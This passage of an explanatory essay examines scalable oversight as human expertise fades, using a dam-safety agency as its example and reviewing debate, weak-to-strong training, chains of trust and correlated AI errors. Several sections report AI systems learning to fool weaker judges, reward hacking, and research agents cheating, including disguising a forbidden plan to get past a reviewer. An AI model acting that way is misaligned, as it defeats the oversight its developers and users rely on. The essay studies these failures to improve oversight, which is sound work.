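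This result also depends on a challenger that can find any error. Real AI systems can't always do that, which leads to a problem that Barnes described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of them false. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which claim is false. The judge can't distinguish this argument from a sound but difficult one. According to the paper on prover–estimator debate, such arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

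An earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the defender write out its whole argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. But the AI that wrote the dam report would have to document every inference in advance, including thousands that nobody disputes. The method also works for a narrower class of problems.

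Prover–estimator debate brings back the narrowing and changes what each AI has to do. It works as follows.

1. The prover breaks its conclusion into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, until it reaches one that a human can judge.

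The estimator no longer has to find the false claim. If the prover has hidden an error that neither AI can locate, the estimator can assign the claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot reliably show that any particular probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

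As a trade-off, the method also rejects some true conclusions. Suppose a conclusion holds only if twenty claims are all true, and exactly one of them is false but nobody knows which. Each claim is then 95 percent likely to be true, although the conclusion is certainly false. Slight doubts about every claim are therefore enough to defeat such an argument, even when it is correct. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its claims.

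This limitation matters for the dam, because the reservoir can stay full only if there is no serious weakness anywhere in the embankment. An AI that argued that there is none by ruling out twenty weaknesses separately could lose the debate even if it was right. It would do better with overlapping evidence, such as several surveys that would each have revealed a leak. If no such evidence exists, the method errs towards rejecting the claim of safety, which protects the town but may deprive the region of water.

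The proof needed expert checking too. Three researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem, and they are now co-authors.

### How many judgements a debate needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and a colleague, proposes a simpler method for the same class of problems. Its example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the defender says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Even without identifying those papers beforehand, a challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed one.

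If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and checking one paper at random would probably miss it. The rules then let the challenger win just by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, so the defender needs a more robust argument to win.

Whether one paper supports the claim may also be a hard question, so the defender may have to break it down again. With three such levels, each giving a one in four chance, a single run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim that a human can judge. The agency would need about 190 runs, with one human judgement in each, to catch a false conclusion 95 percent of the time. Judging every claim at the lowest level would take almost a million judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that can only ask the human questions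 and use the answers can do substantially better on such a problem.

Their guarantee is stronger than the one for prover–estimator debate. It holds for each question, not just on average, and an honest debater can follow the same strategy whatever its opponent does.

However, the proof assumes that the human's judgements are correct. Suppose the judge wrongly rules against the defender in 2 percent of the cases where the disputed claim is true. A true conclusion would then have only about a 2 percent chance of getting through 190 runs without a loss. The agency could allow the defender a few losses, but a false conclusion might lose only 3.5 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent for a true one. Telling the two apart would take more than a thousand judgements. Debate can save the judge a great deal of work, but only if he is very reliable on the narrow points he still has to decide.

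### What happened when people judged debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people judging subjects outside their expertise. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s on supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. Those in the debate conditions then read an exchange between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and answered again. In every condition, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

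The researchers analysed 507 human judgements across five experiments. They also recombined some of the individual answers to see what a group would have decided by vote.

| What happened between the two answers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argued for one answer (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
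| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement was statistically significant for debate on the same question and for both kinds of vote. Discussion among the participants added nothing to the debate, because they had already reached 63.0 percent before they started talking. Asking a different question tested whether people had learned about the topic or only which answer to give. That result was not reliably better than chance, though it looks encouraging.

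An accuracy of 57.6 percent is still poor on two-choice questions, since tossing a coin would be right half the time. The reported percentages match 53 correct answers from 92 people, and sampling error for a group that size is about ten points either way, so the final accuracy cannot be distinguished from coin-tossing. The debate group also began well below 50 percent, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group had. After the exchanges, the two groups were nine points apart, a difference that could easily arise by chance with groups this small.

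Getting 57.6 percent of choices between two statements right corresponds to a d' of about 0.27 on the scale used in the tests of reviewers, and 65.3 percent corresponds to about 0.56. The untrained people in Gan and Gan's illustration fall between these two values, while the trained reviewers would get about 88 percent of such choices right. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a debate of this kind does not make a lay person a competent reviewer.

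People were more often right when they were confident. Participants who had read a debate on the question answered correctly 61.3 percent of the time. When they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were correct 75 percent of the time, but little more than a quarter of answers were that confident. An agency could act only on confident answers and send the rest to an expert, if one were available, but a quarter of the answers it acted on might be wrong.

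The comparison with consultancy probably makes debate look better than it is. The single AI had to defend the false statement in half of its sessions, whereas an ordinary AI system isn't told to give a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes this criticism of earlier studies and uses a fairer comparison, in which the single AI defends its own solution. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that no subject experts verified their statements. Their questions were hard, they note, because the facts were unfamiliar rather than because they needed long chains of reasoning, whereas the dam report presents both difficulties.

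### Verdicts can follow the manner of an argument

A judge may also choose the better advocate instead of the better argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories whose culprits were known. Two AIs accused different suspects, and each of 369 people judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers changed how one side argued but kept the facts of the story the same. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The changed side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, so the change could move judges towards either the right or the wrong verdict.

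The study used only alterations that had swayed at least one AI model and pushed none in the opposite direction, so ordinary differences in style may matter less. But training an AI to win debates could select for similar alterations, because it would reward whatever persuades the judge. The effect also persisted even though participants earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

Liu and colleagues' finding weakens the assumption that truth has a natural advantage in debate. The truthful side may well have an advantage, but a judge who cannot follow the substance has to rely mostly on how each side argues. At the dam agency, a judge can protect himself by looking up the October readings instead of asking which AI sounded more like an engineer.

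### When the judge is another AI

Researchers can use weaker AI models in place of human judges, which lets them test thousands of cases. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 such judgements, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, reading the debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent.

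The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The stronger AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to gain from debate and could still be talked out of a right answer. This fits earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, in which debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could see and quote from a text. When everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The dam agency falls between these two cases, because its staff can see every piezometer reading but may not know the facts about soil and water needed to interpret the readings.

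*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked for a rule that predicts when debate will help. It tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and acted as a critic, and the weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

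In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, the link between these two conditions and success is a hypothesis, but an agency could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

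Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. For a dam agency, accepting fewer wrong solutions matters more than rejecting fewer correct ones. A single independent critique gave judges most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. An agency might get much of the same benefit by asking a second AI to criticise the first one's report. But these judges could test solutions directly, and further rebuttals that narrow the dispute may matter more to someone who can't.

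### A widening gap between the judge and the AIs

A debate between two equally strong AIs does not make the judge any stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games, including debate, and found that every method did worse against a stronger system. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by whom they beat. At a given gap in ratings, debate had the highest success rate.

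In Mafia, another of the games, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent among them, who tries to avoid detection. AI models played both roles. Stronger models were better at both, but general ability improved detection more than deception. That favours the optimistic view that truth has an advantage, as long as the overseer's ability keeps pace with that of the AI it oversees. The study tried only one arrangement of players, and the ratio of five to one may have influenced the result.

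The overseer at the dam agency is losing ability, whereas these studies create a gap by pairing strong AI models with weaker ones. A person who loses a skill may not behave like a smaller model. Still, Carro and colleagues note that in earlier work debate could make things worse when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. Debate may therefore no longer help an agency that waits until its staff understand very little.

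### Debate as a training signal

Debate could also improve the AI before it reaches the agency by making an AI judge's mistakes harder to exploit during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge, and used the known answers to check whether the model was fooling the judge. The model soon learned to exploit the judge when no opponent criticised its answers, but the judge's performance held up throughout training when a critic challenged each answer. At its best, debate closed 45 percent of the performance gap left by training with the weak judge.

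The critic also needs limits, because it can learn to win by exploiting the judge instead of finding real mistakes. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to fool the judge.

Both studies used mathematics, where researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers. Without such a comparison, the developer of a dam-safety AI might not notice that the critic was winning by fooling the judge.

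### Finding the point of disagreement together

The two AIs could also look for the source of their disagreement instead of trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Each AI gives an answer and its reasons. They then identify the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and examine the evidence for it. Each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they still disagree, the judge decides, with the crux already identified.

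The researchers tested this on expert-level exam questions, using weaker AI models rather than humans as judges. On questions where the two AIs initially disagreed and at least one was right, the judges chose correctly 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after a standard debate.

The improvement comes largely from the AIs settling the question themselves. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematical analysis, a judge almost always accepts an answer both AIs agree on, so the judge's own ability matters little when agreement is common. That suits an agency whose staff have lost their expertise, but those staff offer little protection if both AIs agree on the wrong answer. The method assumes that the AIs are generally honest, but even honest AIs that share a blind spot could wrongly agree that the piezometer is faulty.

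Even so, an agency could borrow the step of naming the crux. Narrowing the dispute from whether the dam is safe to whether the readings follow the reservoir level would show a junior engineer which records to fetch.

### Questioning a single AI

If the agency has only one AI, its staff can still question it, which is called consultancy. Consultancy did not help the people in Carro and colleagues' study, but Zhang and colleagues show how a reviewer could get more out of it. They adapt interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover to test its claims. The reviewer accepts a claim only if it has passed enough checks, however convincing the AI's explanation is.

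A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI answers. One way to ensure this is for the reviewer to list every requirement before talking to the AI, then randomly choose which ones to check. The reviewer can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. Questions that only ask the AI for clarification do not count as evidence.

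The reviewer must also carry out the checks correctly, and here lost skill makes a large difference. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes one check when the reviewer makes no mistakes, and c the lowest chance that the reviewer carries the check out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, so q is 0.5, and the agency wants to accept at most 5 percent of false claims. If the reviewer carries out 98 percent of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.51 and five passed checks are enough. A true claim then has at least a 90 percent chance of passing them all, provided the AI answers every question adequately. If the reviewer's reliability falls to 90 percent, she needs six checks, and the guaranteed chance of a true claim passing falls to 53 percent. At 70 percent reliability, she needs seven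 checks, and the guaranteed chance is only 8 percent. A loss of skill can make this guarantee almost useless because a less reliable reviewer needs more checks and makes more mistakes in them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that smaller checks can make up for some of this. In their example, if a person checks an answer by multiplying two tables of numbers directly, the best guarantee is that she accepts a wrong answer at most 6.2 percent of the time. Splitting the same effort among five simpler random checks lowers that limit to 3.3 percent. These figures depend on how demanding each task is assumed to be, and direct multiplication would also have met the 5 percent target if it were assumed to be less demanding. No people took part in the study, so it does not show how reliable real reviewers are.

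For the dam, the hardest part would be writing a complete list. Although an engineer can list every drawing the report should match, she can't easily list every way an embankment might fail, and a random choice from her list can't include any she leaves out.

### Which skills the judge must keep

The judge has to be able to settle the final point. In the example of the October readings, the judge needs to do little more than find a record and read a graph. Other debates about the same dam might end on whether a soil sample looks like the surrounding clay, or whether a particular delay between a change in the reservoir and the instrument's response is normal. Debate can simplify these points only as far as the subject allows, and some of them require judgement no matter how finely the AIs divide the question.

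The judge also has to see whether the point matters. Li and colleagues' method lets the defender break a question down only in ways that people can easily verify, so that the right answers to the smaller questions guarantee the right answer to the larger one. Suppose both AIs argue about the piezometer and neither mentions a layer of sand under the embankment. The judge may decide the dispute correctly and still leave the town in danger. The opponent is supposed to point out such omissions, but if it doesn't, only someone who knows how dams fail will notice them.

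The judge also needs to be in the habit of checking claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, some AI judges treated the critic's objection as testimony rather than as a claim to check, and debate did not help them. People who accept whatever one AI reports could just as easily believe its critic. An agency can at least require judges to record which claim they checked and what they checked it against.

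Finally, judges should know when a question is beyond them. Carro and colleagues' weighted vote worked because people who were more confident were more often right. That may not hold for people who have lost a skill without noticing, as the accounting staff in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' case study did. A former expert might stay confident after her judgement had declined, and a weighted vote would then give her mistakes extra influence. But she may also remember enough to follow an argument that a novice couldn't, and a debate might remind her of things she used to know.

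None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger, because none used judges whose skill had declined. Carro and colleagues recruited people who were not experts in the subjects, Liu and colleagues used puzzles that required no professional training, and the other experiments used AI models as judges. The results therefore apply more to the agency's junior engineers, who never learned to do an analysis, than to an engineer who last did one ten years ago.

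The agency could test whether critiques or debate help its reviewers by using the seeded errors it already tests them with. Reviewers would see some cases with only the AI's report, some with a critique from a second AI, and some with a full debate, and the agency would compare their d' across the three conditions. It should include reviewers with different amounts of recent practice and repeat the test as their skills change. Some critiques should be wrong, because otherwise a reviewer who agrees with every critic would get a perfect score. If the two senior engineers take the test before they retire, the agency will also learn how much debate can narrow the gap between them and their successors.

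## Letting AI systems train and check one another

Debate still needs a person to settle the last disputed point. Two other proposals would remove experts from most of the work. One trains a strong AI on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the AI will become more accurate than the supervisor. The other uses AI systems to check answers, and experts validate only the first of these checkers. If either worked well enough, the dam agency could keep most of its protection even without its senior engineers.

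### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first proposal in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. No such systems existed to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model was almost always more accurate than the small one, probably because it had already learned most of what it needed from its general training and the labels only had to show it which task to do.

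Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy. The student is the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose the agency's junior engineers sort old piezometer records into faulty instruments and real changes in pressure, and get 70 percent right. An AI trained on their labels gets 80 percent right, and would have got 90 percent right with correct labels. The PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 would mean that the AI was no better than the juniors, and a PGR of 1 would mean that their mistakes had not lowered its accuracy.

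On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted its supervisor's labels. But students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The method did worst on this task even though it was the closest to the method's intended use, since developers rely on such predictions when they train AI systems on human feedback.

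If the supervisors lose skill, the student's accuracy can fall for two reasons. Suppose the juniors' accuracy falls from 70 to 60 percent. If the PGR stays at 0.5, the AI's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent. But the PGR may fall too, and at 0.2 the AI would get only 66 percent right. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the PGR was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, and on the language tasks it was lower for smaller supervisors. A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person who has forgotten something, so the example shows only how the two losses combine.

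Later research suggests that results also depend on the gap between supervisor and student and on the number of labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size. In a small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 labels was about as accurate as its supervisor, and one trained on 2,000 did better. With 20,000 labels, the student improved at first and then got worse as training continued.

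The largest reported improvement came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising the PGR for a pair of small models. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23 on a test of preferences between chat replies. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up worsened the coding results. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it made no significant difference. The agents had probably found methods that suited the models and data they worked with.

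An agency without experts could not calculate its own PGR, because both the ceiling and the test require correct labels. It could not tell whether it had recovered 80 percent of the gap or 10 percent.

### Copying mistakes and learning to look right

A student trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels may also learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured this by counting how often the two gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, a student that is always right will agree with it 70 percent of the time. A student that agrees with this supervisor 80 percent of the time must be repeating its mistakes in at least 10 percent of cases. Agreement was consistently high, often well above the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, and rewarding students for confidence reduced the copying further.

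Copying also increased during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could find that peak only by checking the student's answers against the correct ones.

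The juniors' mistakes do more harm when they follow a pattern. The AI has little to imitate if the juniors sometimes misread a graph through carelessness, but it can easily learn a simple rule such as blaming every odd reading on a faulty instrument. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than small AI systems' errors were for the models they tested, because future models will know a great deal about how people think.

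An AI can also learn to produce work that looks right to the people grading it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves an AI with mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an AI writes 100 reports with a wrong unit, which reviewers catch 90 percent of the time, and 100 with a misread piezometer, which they catch 10 percent of the time. If the developer discards every report in which reviewers find an error, 10 reports with a wrong unit and 90 with a misread piezometer remain. Misread piezometers now account for 90 percent of the errors instead of half, although nobody has tried to deceive anyone. An AI trained on the approved reports would learn from this mix of errors.

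An answer to a legal question can look good and still be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions reviewed by legal experts. The best model got 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. Answers that scored higher for relevance tended, if anything, to score lower for correctness. A lay reader can see whether an answer addresses the question, but usually needs a lawyer to find out that a cited article of law doesn't exist. The models had no internet access, and the study does not show that training for approval caused the pattern.

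### A chain of trust

In the other proposal, experts validate one model while they still can, that model helps to validate its successor, and so on. Bowkis and colleagues describe such a plan for AI developers, in which each generation of AI agents supplies the evidence that the next is safe. The dam agency could similarly have its senior engineers test this year's checker before they retire, then use that checker to test its replacement.

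Small losses can add up along such a chain. Suppose each new checker finds 98 percent as many errors as the one before it. The tenth replacement then finds about 82 percent as many as the original (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). If the engineers validated an original that found 90 percent of errors, the tenth replacement would find about 74 percent.

| Detection kept at each replacement | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
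|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The agency might never notice the decline. If it compares each checker only with the previous one, it will see a loss of 2 percent each time, which is easy to dismiss as chance. It would see the whole loss only by testing the latest checker on cases whose answers came from outside the chain, such as the seeded errors the senior engineers left behind.

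The arithmetic assumes that every replacement is slightly worse, but a new model may well be a better checker than the old one. Burns and colleagues tested a chain of training on chess puzzles, in which a small model labelled examples for a larger one, which labelled them for a larger one still. The final model did better than when the smallest model supervised it directly. In preliminary experiments, the chain brought only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting people's preferences. Each model only labelled training examples for the next, so the experiment did not test whether one model could judge another safe to use.

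The chain works only if the experts were right about the first model, because everything later depends on their verdict. Each new model must be close enough in ability to its predecessor for the predecessor to assess it, and a checker that passed its tests on familiar dams must also work on unfamiliar ones. A model that analyses dams well could still be poor at judging other models, so the assessment must cover more than the new model's answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the new model will help to validate the one after it, someone must also estimate how well people will be able to assess that validation work.

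The checker must also be able to detect the new model's mistakes. This is the hardest condition to meet when both models learned from similar data, because whatever led the new model to give a wrong explanation may also lead the checker to accept it.

### How fifteen experts can amount to two

An agency might try to make up for a weak checker by using several and acting on the majority view. How much this helps depends on how independent their judgements are. If n judges are equally good and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, their average is as informative as that of

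n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The formula follows from how random error averages out. Averaging n independent judgements divides the variance of the error by n, but correlation multiplies what remains by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0, fifteen judges count as fifteen, and with a correlation of 1 they count as one. However many judges there are, they can never count as more than 1/ρ.

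*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) applies this formula to people who predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which version does better. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running such tests, looked at screenshots from 50 completed tests and said which version had won. The correlation between their votes was 0.54, so the fifteen amounted to 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8 independent judges. A thousand practitioners with the same correlation would amount to less than 1.9.

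The practitioners were right 48.5 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 tests right. They did no better when they were confident, getting 49.3 percent right.

AI judges showed a similar pattern. Dooskin had a Gemini model vote 16 times on each of several hundred tests, and estimates that the 16 votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. Replacing half the votes with votes from a different Gemini model made little difference. The two models' agreement with each other was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, but their agreement with the real results was only about 0.2. In a later run, the AI repeated all 31 unanimous verdicts that could be compared with an earlier run, but its unanimous verdicts overall were no better than chance.

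The correlation is calculated from the votes alone, so it would also be high among judges who were all correct. Here it points to shared mistakes because the practitioners often agreed but were right no more often than chance. For the dam agency, agreement among AI checkers is therefore weak evidence. If sixteen checkers all flag the piezometer as faulty, the agency may have learned little more than it would from two.

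One reviewer who judges independently could add more than many extra AI votes. If sixteen AI votes are worth two independent ones, the correlation between them is about 0.47. At that correlation, a thousand AI votes would be worth only about 2.1 independent ones. Adding an engineer who is as accurate as a single AI vote, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would raise the total from two independent votes to three. She can do this only while she has the skill to form her own view.

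The practitioners in Dooskin's experiment may never have been able to pick A/B test winners from screenshots, however much they practised, so their results don't show that they had lost a skill. Dooskin also cites an earlier survey in which more than 200 professionals competed for a prize and averaged 2.3 correct predictions out of eight. If a profession could never check the answers to a question, keeping its members in practice will not protect anyone. Here, a company can run the A/B test instead, and the practitioners may still be good at thinking of versions to try.

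This evidence is limited. Dooskin's company sells an AI product for this task, the paper labels the result for the fifteen practitioners as exploratory, and they could have had a slight skill that 50 tests were too few to detect. But the evidence shows why the agency should score its senior engineers as well as the AI. The engineers and the AI may agree about a dam because both understand it or because both learned the same rule of thumb. The agency could find out which by scoring both on old cases in which somebody later dug into the embankment and found the cause.

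### Mistakes that language models share

Much larger studies have found shared mistakes among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

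Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models built on the same architecture, so an agency has some reason to buy its checker from a different developer. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes with one another, even when their companies and architectures differed, so the best available checker may be one of the least independent.

Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that were marked wrong. If the answer key has an error, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. This would affect the results for accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even people working independently would often choose the same one. Neither explanation makes agreement a safe guide, because someone who sees only the models' answers cannot tell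 whether the models are all right or all wrong.

In a smaller comparison, models from different companies also chose some of the same wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to keep giving it when asked repeatedly. The sample was too small to show that the models shared more mistakes than they would by chance.

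Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models that are less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong where its own answer is wrong. In a chain of trust, an older model checking a stronger successor would reject some of the successor's improvements and pass the mistakes they share.

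### AI researchers that reduced ten faults

AI systems have done well at improving other AI systems when they had good tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known faults, one at a time. The faults included deception, flattery, invented claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them, and they largely preserved the models' general abilities.

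A separate program, rather than a human expert, graded each attempt by running the trained model through three to five public benchmarks and combining the scores. Fixed rules marked some of the benchmarks, and AI models graded written answers or transcripts of longer interactions on others. On a further benchmark that the agents had never seen, models trained with the leading method did better than the untrained model for all ten faults. The improved models also did better in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit that simulates situations likely to provoke bad behaviour. People had used their own judgement earlier, to decide which faults to study and which benchmarks measured them well.

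Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers never saw any results. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

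In another experiment, which resembles a link in a chain of trust, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt scored 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after full training. So a model can help improve a somewhat stronger one, at least on faults that an automated audit can detect.

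Monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and some had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code beforehand and confirmed the cheating afterwards. If it didn't recognise some form of cheating when doing the research, it could easily have missed it when monitoring too, and the 2.4 percent would leave those cases out. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

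### Whether the trusted judge disappears

The case for automated checking is strongest where people have too much to read. A checker can examine every page of every report for less than an agency would have to pay engineers, and AI reviewers have already found errors in mathematical papers that human reviewers missed. Wen and colleagues also hope that if researchers find a way to train strong models on weak labels that works across many subjects, they could use it to train AI systems to judge work that has no clear measure of success. Replacing the human judges would lose nothing if they are no better than the A/B practitioners.

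The opposing argument is that automation only moves the need for a trusted judge elsewhere. In the weak-to-strong experiments, someone had to supply correct labels to measure the student's performance. Kim and colleagues advise anyone who uses an AI judge to calibrate it against known answers for each model it grades. Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a coding task, for example, one agent ran the programs it was supposed to assess and read off the answers. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, and Anthropic concludes that people will have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Anthropic also warns of an "alien science" whose ideas people may no longer be able to verify.

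The rest is largely the fuzzy judgement that Bowkis and colleagues warn about, such as whether a benchmark measures what matters. Scientists have made lasting mistakes on such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, and it took new experiments and a new theory to change their minds. An agency deciding whether to keep a reservoir full may not get a chance to correct its mistake. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that their agents have no target to work towards when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

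The opposing case is right about the need for a judge, but having people judge a set of test cases instead of every report can still save a great deal of work. Two engineers who verify 200 cases could calibrate a checker that then reads thousands of reports, using far fewer hours of expert time than if people reviewed them all. The engineers would need at least as much skill, because they would have to choose cases that expose errors the AI and its checker both miss. A good checker also gives the agency less reason to pay for practice, as Gan and Gan showed, and junior staff would not learn to write such cases by approving what the checker had already passed.

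## Relying on a track record when answers cannot be checked

Once its senior engineers have left, the dam agency's only reason to trust the AI may be that it has been right for years. People rely on doctors and accountants they cannot check for much the same reason. Philosophers have asked when such trust is reasonable, and statistics can show how much a run of past successes proves. The answers to both questions depend on who could check the earlier work.

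### Trusting someone who has the evidence

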